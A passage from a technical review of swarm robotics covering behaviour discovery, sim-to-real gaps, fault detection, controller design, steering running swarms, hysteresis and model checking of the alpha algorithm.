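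Slightly more complex swarms can form more patterns. Mattson and Brown gave each robot a second one-bit sensor, pointing at an angle, and found two further patterns, a ring inside another ring and a closed loop with dents in it. In *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots*, Mattson, Clark and Brown (2023) returned to a single sensor but mixed two programs in one swarm of 24. They found 23 patterns, 18 of them new for such robots. In one, a line of robots chases fleeing robots, and in another, robots running one program surround those running the other.

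| Robots | Patterns found | New |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, one program | 5 | 1 |
| Two sensors, one program | 7 | 2 |
| One sensor, two programs in the swarm | 23 | 18 |

The mixed swarms had about 189 billion possible settings, even with wheel speeds restricted to steps of 0.1, and each run of the search simulated 5,000 of them. The behaviour counts are therefore lower limits, and they also depend on which behaviours the researchers regarded as interesting and distinct.

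### What the search overlooks

A search can only reward differences that show up in its measurements. A swarm that has split into two tight, motionless clumps has practically the same five numbers as one standing still in a ring of the same radius. In both, the average speed and rotation are zero, the spread is the same, and every robot is about equally far from the centre. The search would therefore treat a broken swarm and an intact ring as the same behaviour. Relatedly, Vega and Nowzari's formal framework defines a group behaviour as a label for certain values of chosen measurements.

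Mattson and Brown tried to avoid hand-picked measurements by training a neural network on pictures of the robots' tracks. The network learned to give similar numbers to a picture and a rotated, cropped copy of it, and different numbers to a picture of another swarm. A person then labelled a small share of the pictures to refine the network. They tested it on two examples of one behaviour and one of another, checking whether the matching pair had the closest numbers. For robots with one sensor, this happened 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the five hand-picked measurements. With two sensors, the figures were 74% and 68%.

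The learned description still had gaps. The team's own search never found the dented loop, although random sampling found it once in 160 programs and a search using the hand-made numbers sometimes did.

Clustering can also lose rare behaviours, because a pattern that only a few programs produce may never become the example shown for its cluster. For mixed swarms, the best combination of description and clustering found fewer than nine distinct patterns per run on average. Clustering 5,000 random programs did about as well in some set-ups, which suggests that much of the novelty search went into swarms whose measurements differed but which looked disordered to a person. Mattson, Clark and Brown then dropped the clustering and showed a person the three most novel behaviours after each of 50 rounds. This raised the average to about 17, compared with about 12 when the person looked at 150 random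 programs. The researchers did the judging themselves, so other people might list different patterns.

The "random" category includes swarms whose robots crash into walls or do not move at all, and the researchers set these aside as uninteresting. That is reasonable when collecting patterns, but a safety engineer would want to see such failures. These studies also vary the program while keeping the number of robots and the arena fixed. An engineer with a finished program could instead keep it fixed and vary the group size, starting positions and sensor errors to look for unusual behaviour.

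### Which discoveries survive on real robots

A search can also find behaviours that exist only in the simulator. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, tested this with eight small wheeled robots that cost about $80 each. They measured the robots and adjusted the simulator to match. The robots could drive at 20 centimetres per second but failed to detect neighbours at that speed, so the team limited the simulated robots to 9 centimetres per second. They also matched the simulated collision friction to what they saw on the floor.

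Searches in this adjusted simulator produced 30 programs with a recognisable pattern. About two thirds of these reproduced the pattern on the real robots at the first attempt, and 27 did so within three attempts, with no changes to the programs. The team then repeated the search in a simulator with almost none of the adjustments. That search produced 18 programs, of which four worked the first time and five worked within three attempts.

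Two of the five patterns, milling and wall-following, appeared only in the unadjusted simulator and never worked on the real robots. In that simulator, robots slide past one another and along walls without friction, but the real ones collided head-on and stuck, or dragged against the wall. Both patterns might still be possible for robots with different bodies.

The same gap can hide real behaviours. In early tests, collisions stalled some robots and caused pile-ups until the team fitted bump shields. A simulator without friction would not have shown the stalls or pile-ups.

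The results also depended on the description of the swarm's behaviour. In three runs, the search never returned dispersal when it used the five hand-made numbers, but returned it about twice per run when it used the learned description. The hand-made numbers often failed to separate dispersal from disorder, probably because none of them measures the spacing between neighbours.

### Agents that vote on whether something has changed

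No search before deployment covers every condition, so some researchers want the agents to detect emergence as it happens. O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke (2014) argue in *Towards Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* that emergent behaviour is impossible to predict and so must be detected while the system runs. "Impossible" seems too strong, since the flocking and decision models allow some prediction, but behaviour those models leave out must still be detected at run time. A central monitor may be impractical, because no single robot sees the whole swarm.

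*Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* (O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, 2017) describes DETect, an algorithm that relies on the idea that a group-level change alters the relationship between an agent and its surroundings. For example, in open space a robot's speed has little to do with how close its nearest neighbour is, but in a crowd the two become linked. Each agent monitors such relationships for itself. When a relationship changes markedly, the agent checks whether others have noticed a similar change. The agents report emergence only if enough of them agree.

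Suppose ten robots check once a second, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm per check, and at least five must agree to raise a group alarm. The chance of a false group alarm is then about 0.00006 per check, or roughly one every four hours. One robot alone would raise a false alarm about every 20 seconds. If a real change affects all ten robots and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing it at a given check, the group detects it at that check about 83% of the time.

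Both results depend on conditions that a real swarm may not meet. A gust of wind disturbs neighbouring robots together, so their errors are not independent and the group raises more false alarms. A change that affects only part of the group may not reach the quorum. If three of the ten robots are stuck and all three detect it, two of the other seven would have to raise a false alarm at the same moment to reach the quorum, which happens about 4% of the time.

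A detector that compares the present with the recent past can miss slow changes. Suppose the spacing between robots grows by 1% per minute and the alarm requires a 10% change from one minute to the next. The spacing grows by about 82% in an hour, but the alarm never sounds. Comparing with a fixed reference from the start of the mission would catch this drift, but would also raise an alarm at every planned change in the swarm's behaviour.

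An agreed alarm shows only that something has changed. A newly formed flock and a newly jammed crowd could both trigger it, so someone has to find out which it is.

### Robots that compare themselves with the swarm

Fault detection is the narrower problem of determining whether one robot is behaving differently from the rest. *SyncSBC* (Raveendra, Mattson and Brown, 2026) describes a swarm that does this without a central computer. Each robot has a single forward-facing distance sensor and a copy of the same neural network. The network estimates whether the whole swarm is aggregating, dispersing or in cyclic pursuit, using only that robot's recent readings.

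The robots then exchange their conclusions with others in radio range. In one version, a robot treats a behaviour as confirmed only when both it and its neighbours accept it, so a single "not ready" delays the decision. In the other, the robots keep a shared list of which members accept each behaviour.

This gives each robot a way to notice its own fault. If its neighbours agree that the swarm is dispersing but its own readings keep indicating something else, it raises its estimate that it is abnormal. Raveendra and colleagues tested this on eight real robots. In one test, they halted a robot while the others dispersed. In the other, two robots ran different programs from the other six. The altered robots' estimates rose in both tests.

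The halted-robot case is encouraging because the same kind of fault, a robot that cannot move but still sends messages, anchored the beacon-seeking swarm. But two scenarios are too few to establish a detection rate, and Raveendra and colleagues report neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. Their figure of more than 95% accuracy is for recognising which of the three behaviours the swarm is showing. It comes from simulation, and the training and test readings were separate stretches of the same runs, so accuracy on new runs could be lower.

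The robots also used their shared conclusions to change behaviour together, from cyclic pursuit to aggregation and then to dispersal. With either version of the agreement step, the last robot switched at most two seconds after the first. Without it, the gaps were 18 and 26 seconds. Each figure comes from a single run.

In their experiments, Raveendra and colleagues' robots detected abnormal members of the swarm but did not expel, repair or work around them, and the researchers leave self-healing to future work. Adrien (2026) overstates the result in a September news report, *Cet essaim de robots sait faire le ménage dans ses propres rangs*, by writing that the swarm can clean up its own ranks.

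The design has other gaps. The network's probabilities for the three behaviours always add up to one, so a swarm doing something else would at best produce an uncertain classification. Because each robot compares itself with the majority, a fault that affects most of the swarm would make the healthy robots look abnormal. A robot whose motors weaken gradually might for a long time produce readings that resemble dispersal, and a robot with damaged control software may be unable to judge itself. Taken literally, the rule that one "not ready" holds up a decision would also let a single faulty robot stop the whole swarm from switching.

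## Controlling a swarm through its local rules

An engineer who finds an unwanted group behaviour still has to find a local rule that produces the wanted one. This is the inverse problem of swarm engineering. A simulator does not solve it directly, because it computes the group's behaviour from a given rule. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, attribute the difficulty to the loose coupling between robots. The designer cannot know in advance which robots will interact, or when, because that depends on what happens while the swarm runs. There may be several rules that produce the behaviour, or none that the robots can carry out.

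### Trial and error

The result of adjusting a rule by hand depends on the designer's skill, according to *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026). A more systematic approach is to try many combinations of settings and map the outcomes. *Visual collective behaviors on spherical robots* (2024) did this for a flock of ten robots. It varied the strengths of attraction and alignment from 0 to 0.3 and ran five four-minute experiments at each setting. Milling was limited to alignment above 0.1 and attraction between 0.06 and 0.17. At attraction below 0.03, the flock could alternate between milling and moving together in one direction.

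Such maps take a long time to make. Ten values for each of two strengths give 100 settings, and five four-minute runs at each would take 33 hours. A third strength with ten values would raise this to two weeks of continuous running.

Mapping behaviours in simulation is faster, but the map may be slightly wrong, as it was for the drones near Bordeaux. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* mapped behaviours in simulation and then tested selected settings on small wheeled robots. Most of the behaviours also appeared on the robots, but milling was stable over a narrower range of settings than in simulation.

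### Evolving a controller or assembling one from parts

In automatic design, the designer chooses a score for the group, such as the number of trips between food and nest, and a program searches in simulation for the controller with the highest score. In neuro-evolution, the controller is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds. EvoStick, a simple method of this kind, starts with 100 random networks. It tests them all, keeps the best 20, replaces the other 80 with randomly altered copies of those 20, and repeats.

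AutoMoDe, a family of methods associated with IRIDIA, assembles controllers from tested parts instead. One version, Chocolate, has six ready-made behaviours, such as stopping, driving towards light and moving towards neighbours, and six conditions for switching between them, such as reaching a black patch of floor. Chocolate searches for a good combination of these parts and tunes their settings.

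Hasselmann and colleagues compared Chocolate with nine neuro-evolutionary methods on five missions for 20 e-pucks in an arena of about 5 square metres. Each method produced ten controllers per mission, using up to 200,000 simulation runs per controller, or up to 100 million runs in total. The team then loaded the controllers onto real robots unchanged. They also included a random walk as a lower bound.

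In simulation, the evolved networks did about as well as Chocolate and sometimes better. On the real robots, they did at best slightly better than the random walk. Chocolate's scores fell too, but much less, and it clearly beat all nine evolutionary methods across the five missions. The nine methods' differences in simulation disappeared on the real robots, so simulated scores would not have helped an engineer choose between them.

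Hasselmann and colleagues attribute this reality gap to overfitting, as does *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms*. A search with a lot of freedom settles on controllers that rely on details found only in the simulator. A bad simulator alone would not explain the gap, because the random walk scored about the same in simulation and on the floor, and Chocolate had used the same simulator. Simulated robots slid past one another and along walls, while real ones got stuck and clustered there. The real robots also differed slightly in their sensors and motors, which disrupted the orderly circular paths seen in simulation. Both problems grew worse where robots crowded together, so a small error in modelling one contact could change where the whole group went.

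Chocolate's smaller choice of behaviours limits both overfitting and what Chocolate can produce. It would need new modules for a robot with a new ability, such as laying artificial pheromone. Neural networks also grow when robots gain abilities. EvoStick's network for the ordinary e-puck has 50 weights, while the network for pheromone-laying e-pucks in *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms* has 427, which presumably leaves more room for overfitting. *Simulate Less, Expect More* suggests making simulated robots less capable than the real ones, so that the real robots can do everything a successful simulated controller requires.

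The score can also reward unintended behaviour. In one of the five missions, robots had to pass through a gate from north to south, and the score subtracted every passage in the wrong direction. Otherwise, robots could have scored well by driving back and forth through the gate. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) warns that rewarding particular actions can impose the designer's solution, so it scored evolved e-pucks only on the time they spent over food. But a score that measures only the outcome may give a search too little guidance early on, when hardly any controller achieves anything. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* avoids writing a score by having people demonstrate the behaviour with a control tool, and it tested the learned controllers on real TurtleBot 4 robots.

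### Patterns with a proof

For some patterns, an engineer can derive the rule from the goal and prove that it works. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (Coppola, Guo and colleagues, 2018) does this for robots that cannot communicate, have no leader or memory, and do not know their own positions or the target pattern. Each robot occupies a cell on a grid and senses only which of the eight surrounding cells contain other robots. It can be in 2⁸ − 1 = 255 local states, excluding the case with no neighbours.

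Suppose four robots have to form a small triangle, with three in a row and one above the middle. In the finished triangle, the top robot has neighbours to the south-west, south and south-east. The left robot has neighbours to the east and north-east, and so on. These four local states are the desired states, and every robot follows the same rule:

1. If it is in a desired state, it stays where it is.
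2. Otherwise it moves to an adjacent cell, if it can do so safely. The cell must be empty and within sensing range, and the move must leave the robot and all its previous neighbours connected.
3. If it has no safe move, it waits.

The rule does not describe a triangle, so the proof has to show that the robots will still form one. First, a computer checks that the triangle is the only arrangement in which every robot stays put, so the group cannot settle into any other shape. The researchers then check how one robot's local state can change as it and its neighbours move. If those changes meet certain conditions, some sequence of moves leads to the triangle from any connected starting arrangement, and the group cannot get trapped in a cycle.

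Checking how one robot's state changes takes the same work whatever the size of the swarm, but checking that the pattern is unique does not. With N robots and S states in which a robot stays put, the number of combinations to consider is

(S + N − 1)! / (N! (S − 1)!)

There are 35 combinations for four robots and four states, and about 69 billion for 20 robots and 20 states, although simple tests quickly rule out many of them.

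Coppola and colleagues simulated triangles of four and nine robots and a hexagon of six, running each 100 times, and the pattern formed every time. They then restricted the moves so that every robot nearby would keep a neighbour directly to its north, south, east or west. With this restriction, the triangles formed in far fewer steps, but the hexagon never formed. Its robots kept reshuffling because the restriction made some of the hexagon's local states unreachable. This failure was predictable from the conditions in the proof before anyone ran the swarm, a rare case in which an engineer could foresee the group effect of changing a local rule.

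The guarantee is that the pattern will eventually form, with no limit on how long that takes. It assumes that the robots agree on which way is north, that each can tell whether a neighbour is moving, and that the swarm has exactly as many robots as the pattern needs. If one robot broke down, the others might never settle. The method also worked in simulations with continuous movement, but the researchers did not test it on physical robots.

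### Learning a task with several stages

*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* presents PhySwarm, a learned controller for tasks with several stages, such as foraging. It treats the swarm as a set of densities, one for each stage, and each density changes through three processes:

- **Advection** is directed movement, for example towards food or the nest.
- **Diffusion** is movement from crowded places to emptier ones.
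- **Reaction** is the switching of robots from one stage to another, which never changes their total number.

These processes determine the velocity of an individual robot:

v = u − (D/ρ)∇ρ

Here u is a weighted mixture of pulls towards food, the nest and other targets, ρ is the local density of robots, and ∇ρ shows how steeply the density rises and in which direction. D sets how strongly robots spread out. Suppose the density falls from 4 to 2 robots per square metre over one metre. If D = 0.03 square metres per second, a robot halfway along, where the density is 3, gets an extra velocity of 0.03 × 2/3 = 0.02 metres per second towards the emptier side.

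A neural network on each robot sets the weights in u, the value of D and the rates of switching between stages, all within fixed limits. Training rewards the network for progress on the task and penalises it when the swarm's density or the robots' motion departs from the equations. In simulated foraging, the network kept D high while the robots searched. Once they found food, it shifted the weights towards food and then towards the nest.

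PhySwarm delivered more food than a hand-written controller and than versions of itself with fixed settings. When some robots failed partway through, deliveries continued more slowly. The simulations used 8 to 48 e-pucks, and the physical tests used eight in an arena of 3 by 1 metres. Density is hard to estimate in a small or scattered group, a limitation noted in the study, so eight robots are a demanding test but a poor basis for judging how the method would scale. PhySwarm solves only part of the inverse problem, because the designer still has to choose the stages, the possible switches between them, the pulls and the rewards for each task.

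### What learning adds to the prediction problem

An engineer can vary the alignment weight in a hand-written flocking rule to find where order breaks down. A network with 427 weights has no single equivalent number to vary, and changing any one weight may affect everything the robot does. For this reason, *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* describes evolved networks as black-box controllers. PhySwarm is easier to inspect because an engineer can read off how strongly a robot is driven to spread out, though not why its network produced that value.

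An engineer can still vary the conditions instead of the program. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tested learned controllers, without retraining them, in simulated buildings that differed from the training corridor. Such tests can find conditions under which a group breaks down, but they cannot rule out failures in untested conditions, and tests in simulation alone do not cover the reality gap. Retraining also makes earlier results unreliable, because the new network may behave differently even if the task and score are the same.

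### Steering a swarm that is already running

The most direct way to change a working swarm's behaviour is to broadcast a new setting to every robot, as the team near Bordeaux did with its drones' alignment gain. *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments* (2020) describes a swarm whose robots can travel together in one direction, circle a stationary centre as a ring, or cluster and orbit as one body. Each behaviour has its own region of settings, but the ring also appeared in the other two regions. Sending the right setting may therefore not be enough, because the result can also depend on what the swarm is doing when the message arrives. The boundaries between the regions also differed for the swarm's robotic boats, which used other settings.

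A broadcast may also reach only some of the robots, leaving the swarm running two programs at once. Mixed swarms of simple robots formed 18 patterns that had not appeared in swarms with one program, so a partial update could produce a behaviour that neither program produces alone.

An operator can also influence the whole group through a few robots. These leaders may be visible, like the four Kilobots that marked the origin of the coordinate system for the others. Every robot must be able to recognise visible leaders, and Coppola and colleagues point out that anonymous robots cannot do this. Hidden leaders look like any other robot and ignore their neighbours.

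The alignment rule from the flocking model shows how a few leaders could steer a swarm. Suppose one robot in every neighbourhood of ten always heads north and the other nine start out heading east, with no noise. Averaging the headings turns the nine by about 6 degrees in the first step. They are halfway to north after 8 steps and within 10 degrees of it after 23. If only one robot in a hundred is a leader, the others take nearly 90 steps to turn halfway. The leaders fly north while the others are still flying mostly east, so without a rule that keeps the group together, the leaders may leave the group before the others have turned. Noise also matters, since the Kilobots that rotated in an arena followed a hidden leader only at intermediate noise levels.

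A "sheepdog" robot drives the others from outside by using their rule for avoiding it. The intruder drone near Bordeaux accidentally did something similar when its approach made the whole group turn. *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024) applied automatic design to robots that shepherd other robots. A sheepdog does not need access to the other robots' programs, so it would be useful with a swarm that no longer accepts commands. But the same rule lets an outsider drive the swarm, and a group that scatters when approached would be hard to herd.

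### Marks in the environment

Ants follow pheromone, so an agent that lays it in the right places could guide them without touching them or sending messages. Pitteri, Guizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Ant swarm functional control via stigmergic Reinforcement Learning agents*, tested this in simulation with 300 ants and 30 added agents. The ants moved on a grid, laid pheromone and tended to step towards it. When they were not very sensitive to pheromone or moved very randomly, they wandered without forming trails. The agents laid more pheromone per step than the ants and learned where to walk through reinforcement learning.

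The team wanted the ants to form trails of any shape, a weaker goal than moving them into one exact arrangement. It calls this weaker goal functional controllability. It scored how trail-like the result was, with 0 as the best possible score, and clear trails appeared above about −1.6.

| Set-up | Average score over all ant settings |
|---|---|
| 300 ants only | −5.99 |
| With 30 extra ants that laid as much pheromone as the agents | −3.63 |
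| With 30 trained agents | −1.43 |

In the middle row, extra pheromone alone produced dense clusters rather than trails, so the trails depended on how the trained agents moved. The agents also produced trails at settings where the ants alone would have wandered, in effect shifting the threshold between disorder and order without changing any ant's rule.

The trained agents' average score is only just above −1.6, with a standard deviation of 1.42, so some runs fell well short. Of ten controllers trained with the same procedure, seven worked well, two failed occasionally and one never produced trails. No training could enable the agents to steer extremely noisy ants, because those ants hardly respond to pheromone. The agents worked until the end of every run, so the results do not show whether the trails would have lasted without them.

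Light can guide a swarm in a similar way. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior*, built robots that move at random and do not communicate. Each draws its speed v from a distribution like that of particles in a gas:

p(v²) = (1/E) e^(−v²/E)

E, the average of the squared speed v², is the equivalent of temperature. Quadrupling E doubles a robot's typical speed. The robots had to move an object towards a lamp, and each used a high temperature in bright light and a low one in the dark. The object cast a shadow behind it, so the robots in front moved fast and spread out like a gas, while those behind moved slowly and stayed together like a liquid. The object moved towards the light, presumably because more robots were pushing from behind than from the front. A swarm of 1,200 robots also moved it past an obstacle and along a winding path.

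In these runs, larger swarms moved the object further and delivered it sooner, with no extra computation for any robot. But the operator controls the group only through the lamp. Any other light or shadow would also change the robots' temperature, and so might steer the swarm.

### What a human operator can adjust

Operators need settings whose effects they can understand. *Temperament Engineering* (Hunt, 2026) proposes giving each robot a value between 0 and 1 for each of five traits borrowed from animal research: boldness, exploration, activity, aggressiveness and sociability. An operator who sees boldness = 0.2 can expect the robot to avoid known risks, and can change the value without knowing anything about the robot's controller.

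Hunt suggests designing a mixture of temperaments across a swarm instead of giving every robot the same one. On a patrol, most robots could have low activity and keep going for a long time, while a few with high activity wait to respond quickly to events. Robots already differ because of wear, battery charge and poor calibration, and Hunt would replace some of this accidental variation with deliberate variation. The part of a temperament set by software can be reset during a mission, but the part that comes from the robot's body cannot.

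Temperament can also respond to circumstances. In its simplest form, a robot's value is

τ = τ₀ + β(c − c̄)

where τ₀ is its usual value, c is a cue such as battery charge, c̄ is the cue's expected value and β is the strength of the response. A robot with a usual activity of 0.5 and β = 0.8 would reduce its activity to 0.26 if its battery were at 30% when 60% was normal. Hunt warns that a large β can make things worse in a noisy or quickly changing environment, because the response may lag behind the cue or overshoot.

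*Temperament Engineering* is a proposal and reports no trial of a designed swarm. Its main risk seems to be that an operator can understand how a setting affects one robot without being able to predict how it affects the group. An operator who lowers every robot's boldness can expect each robot to be more careful, but many careful robots in front of a narrow gap might all wait for one another.

### Why undoing a change may not undo its effect

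Adjusting a swarm's control parameter may make hardly any difference far from a threshold, but the same adjustment near one can change the group's behaviour drastically. The effect also takes time to spread from robot to robot, so an operator may adjust the parameter again before the first adjustment has taken effect. Reversing an adjustment may fail to restore the earlier behaviour, which is called hysteresis. For example, the simulated animal groups stayed parallel at settings that had previously made them circle.

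Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, analyse a model in which the knob is the number of robots. At any moment, s robots work freely, g share space or radio channels with others, and f are stuck interfering with one another. For N robots in total, g = N − s − f and

ds/dt = −2k₁s² − k₂sg − k₃sf + k₄g

df/dt = 2k₅g² + k₆gf − k₇f

In the first equation, free robots stop being free when they meet a robot in any of the three states, and k₄g is the rate at which sharing robots become free again. In the second, sharing robots get stuck when they meet one another or stuck robots, and k₇f is the rate at which stuck robots get loose. The term k₆gf is a positive feedback because each stuck robot makes others more likely to get stuck.

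Kuckling and colleagues found that for some settings the model has two stable outcomes at the same swarm size. Solving the equations with one of their settings (k₁ = 0.001, k₂ = 0.1, k₃ = 0.06, k₄ = 10, k₅ = 0.15, k₆ = 0.3 and k₇ = 0.8) gives the following numbers of free robots after the swarm settles at each size.

| Robots in the swarm | Free robots if the swarm grew to this size | Free robots if it shrank to this size |
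|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 36 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| 37 | 36.5 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 39.3 | 14.7 |
| 46 | 44.4 | 11.2 |
| 47 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

Between 30 and 46 robots, each added robot increases the number working freely by almost one. Adding the 47th jams the swarm, and the number working freely falls from 44 to 11. Removing that robot doesn't clear the jam; the operator has to reduce the swarm to 36. A swarm of 40 could therefore have 39 robots working freely or only 15, depending on whether it grew to that size without jamming or shrank to it after a jam.

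The collapse is also slow, because opposing influences almost cancel near the threshold, as they do in a flock. In this model a stuck robot gets loose after 1.25 units of time on average, but a rough calculation suggests that the jam caused by the 47th robot takes more than 100 units to develop. That swarm would look healthy in a 50-unit trial. Kuckling and colleagues say such a system runs on "borrowed time", although a short enough mission might end before the breakdown.

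There is better evidence for the two outcomes than for hysteresis. Kuckling and colleagues simulated a warehouse system that the company EMHS is developing, in which robots carry goods while hanging from a grid of rails. They ran the simulation 96 times at each arrival rate. At around 10,000 arrivals per hour a few runs became congested, and at somewhat higher rates some runs worked at full speed while others collapsed almost completely. In a different simulation, with 1,000 runs for each group size, small robots gathering objects did best in groups of about six. With ten or more robots, some runs succeeded and others jammed. Neither simulation added robots and then removed them, so the hysteresis in the table is a prediction of the model.

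Other studies did reverse a change. *Swarming, swirling and stasis in sequestered bristle-bots* (2013) added small vibrating robots to a dish, one every 30 seconds until there were 16, then removed them one at a time, and measured hysteresis in the transition between their group behaviours. *Swarm of One* (2023) describes Loopy, a body of identical robotic cells joined together, which forms a shape with several lobes. Changing one parameter step by step reduced the number of lobes from five to two, and returning it to its starting value left Loopy with three.

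Hysteresis also complicates automatic control. Some swarms regulate themselves by having robots withdraw from crowded areas, but Kuckling and colleagues warn that near a threshold even this response can trigger a sudden jump in performance. An operator clearing a jam should expect to go well past the setting at which it began. It is safer to keep the swarm far enough below the threshold that a few extra robots will not push it over.

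A swarm can also appear to have two states because it responds slowly. *Orientational hysteresis in swarms of active particles in external field* (2015) attributes this hysteresis to the competition between an outside influence and the time the group needs to change direction. If the influence reverses before the group has caught up, the group's direction depends on its recent past even when only one state is stable. An engineer can tell the two cases apart by repeating the sweep of settings more slowly. Hysteresis caused by delay shrinks as the sweep slows down, while hysteresis caused by two stable states largely remains, unless random fluctuations have time to push the group from one state to the other.

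## Proving and testing group-level properties

A swarm that jams only after 100 units of time will pass every shorter trial. Simulations, too, can show that a swarm breaks a requirement but not that it never will. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) concludes that testing and simulation alone do not provide enough evidence to certify autonomous robots, and recommends adding formal methods, which prove mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated requirement.

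Model checking is the formal method that swarm researchers use most. The engineer writes the requirement as a formula, and a program then explores every state that a model can reach. Winfield, Sa and colleagues argued in *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* that swarms need such specifications to move from the laboratory into real engineering.

### "Always eventually connected"

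The standard test case is the alpha algorithm, which is meant to keep robots with short-range radios together. Each robot drives forward and regularly sends a message to check which robots are in range. If fewer than α robots answer, it turns round, on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. Once enough robots answer again, it turns in a random direction, which stops the swarm from collapsing.

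Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, wrote the requirement in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Let "con" mean that a robot has at least α others in range. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually", so there are three obvious candidates:

| Formula | Meaning | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| G con | The robot is connected at every moment | Too strict, because the algorithm works by letting robots lose contact and turn back |
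| F con | The robot is connected at some moment | Too weak, because a robot that starts in the swarm and then leaves for good satisfies it |
| G F con | At every moment, a connection still lies ahead | Allows any delay, however long |

Dixon and colleagues required every robot to satisfy G F con, "always eventually connected". Even this does not quite capture the group requirement. If α is 1, four robots could split into two pairs that drive away from each other, and every robot would still satisfy the formula. Dixon and colleagues note this, but it did not affect their results because they checked only two or three robots.

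The choice of formula also determines whether a failure can be seen in a trial. "No robot ever enters this area" fails as soon as a robot enters. No trial of limited length can disprove "always eventually connected", because a robot that has been alone for an hour might still reconnect. A model checker can disprove it, because a model with a limited number of states must eventually repeat one. If the checker finds a loop in which a robot never reconnects, the robot could repeat that loop forever.

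### Two robots pass and three fail

Dixon and colleagues placed the robots on a square grid with wrap-around edges to make the number of states finite. Each robot occupies one square, faces north, south, east or west, and moves one square per step. It is either in its normal forward mode or trying to get back to the swarm. At first its radio reaches only the eight surrounding squares, and α is 1. The program, NuSMV, checks the formula on every path from every allowed starting arrangement. It returns "true" if the formula holds on all of them. Otherwise it returns "false" and prints a failing path.

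The answer depended on how the model treated time.

| Assumption about timing | Two robots | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| One robot may take many steps before another moves, but none stops forever | Fails | Fails |
| Each robot moves once per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| Robots move one at a time in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| All robots move at once | Holds | Fails |

Dixon and colleagues judged that simultaneous movement best matched real robots, although they had expected the most irregular timing to be the most realistic, since no two robots run at exactly the same speed. In the failing paths, one robot took several steps while the other could not react to the lost contact. Real robots check their connections many times per step, so two that lose contact turn round at almost the same moment.

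When three robots move simultaneously, one can permanently lose contact with the others. In one case, two robots start one directly behind the other, both heading north, and the third starts beside the rear one, heading south. After one step the third robot has lost contact, so it turns round and drives north, two squares behind the nearer of the other two. The leading pair are still in range of each other, so neither reacts. All three travel at the same speed, so the gap never closes.

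Neither extending the radio's range to two squares nor raising α to 2 removed the problem. A separate simulation with the same starting positions produced the same kinds of failure. The model checker had found a known flaw without being directed to it. The flaw can occur whenever a single link joins a robot or group of robots to the rest of the swarm, and the algorithm's designer, Julien Nembrini, had already developed a "beta" version to deal with it.

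A result of "false" means that at least one path fails. It does not show whether a robot gets lost in one run out of two or one in a million.

### Why the early studies stopped at three robots

On a grid of n × n squares, one robot has n² positions, four directions and two modes, so r robots have

(n² × 4 × 2)^r

states. One robot on a 5 × 5 grid has 200. Two have 40,000, three have 8 million, and ten would have about 10²³. Extra variables that record whose turn it is increase the totals further. For three robots on an 8 × 8 grid that move once per round in any order, the total was about 2.8 billion. Checks of two robots usually took less than two minutes, while some checks of three took several hours. Researchers call this growth state explosion.

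Earlier tests of this algorithm typically used about 40 robots. Dixon and colleagues argue that testing with two or three is still useful, because very small swarms are harder for the algorithm to handle. That is reasonable for finding faults, but it does not help to establish that a large swarm works, because crowding, bands and other behaviours described earlier appear only in larger groups.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

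If the robots are identical, an engineer may not need to know which robot is doing what. Konur, Dixon and Fisher applied this idea to foraging robots. Their model records how many robots are resting, searching and so on, and ignores where they are. This is called a counting abstraction. With m activities and N robots, the number of states falls from m^N to

(N + m − 1)! / (N! (m − 1)!)

For 20 robots and five activities, that is a reduction from about 95 trillion to 10,626.

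The result resembles a mean-field model, but it keeps whole numbers of robots and the effects of chance. A probabilistic model checker can then calculate how likely a requirement is to hold, not just whether it holds. Konur and colleagues used PRISM, one such checker, to check properties such as the swarm's energy. In the direct-switching swarm from the section on collective decisions, ten robots that each back A or B have 1,024 states if the model tracks them individually, but only 11 if it counts the supporters of A. The smaller model is enough to calculate the 40% chance, given in that section, that all ten end up backing a slightly worse option.

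A count can express "fewer than a tenth of the robots are stationary", but not "every robot that loses contact regains it", because it does not record which robots lost contact. Farrell, Luckcuck and Fisher note in *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) that this counting method had so far been used only for swarms whose robots all behave alike.

### Removing equivalent arrangements

Another way to reduce the number of states is to treat equivalent arrangements as one. Three robots travelling north in a row are equivalent to three travelling east in a row, or three travelling north two squares further along. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2019) fixes one robot's position and direction and describes the others relative to it. Instead of moving that robot north, the model moves the others south.

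For three robots on an 8 × 8 grid with a fixed order of movement, this cut the number of states from about 403 million to 3.1 million. The largest grid the team could check with three robots grew from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16, and one check that had taken almost 10 hours took 7 minutes. The method helps much less with larger swarms because it removes only one robot's position and direction from the calculation, and checking four robots still exceeded a five-day limit. By restricting the starting positions, the team did find a failing path for four robots, which showed that the requirement does not always hold.

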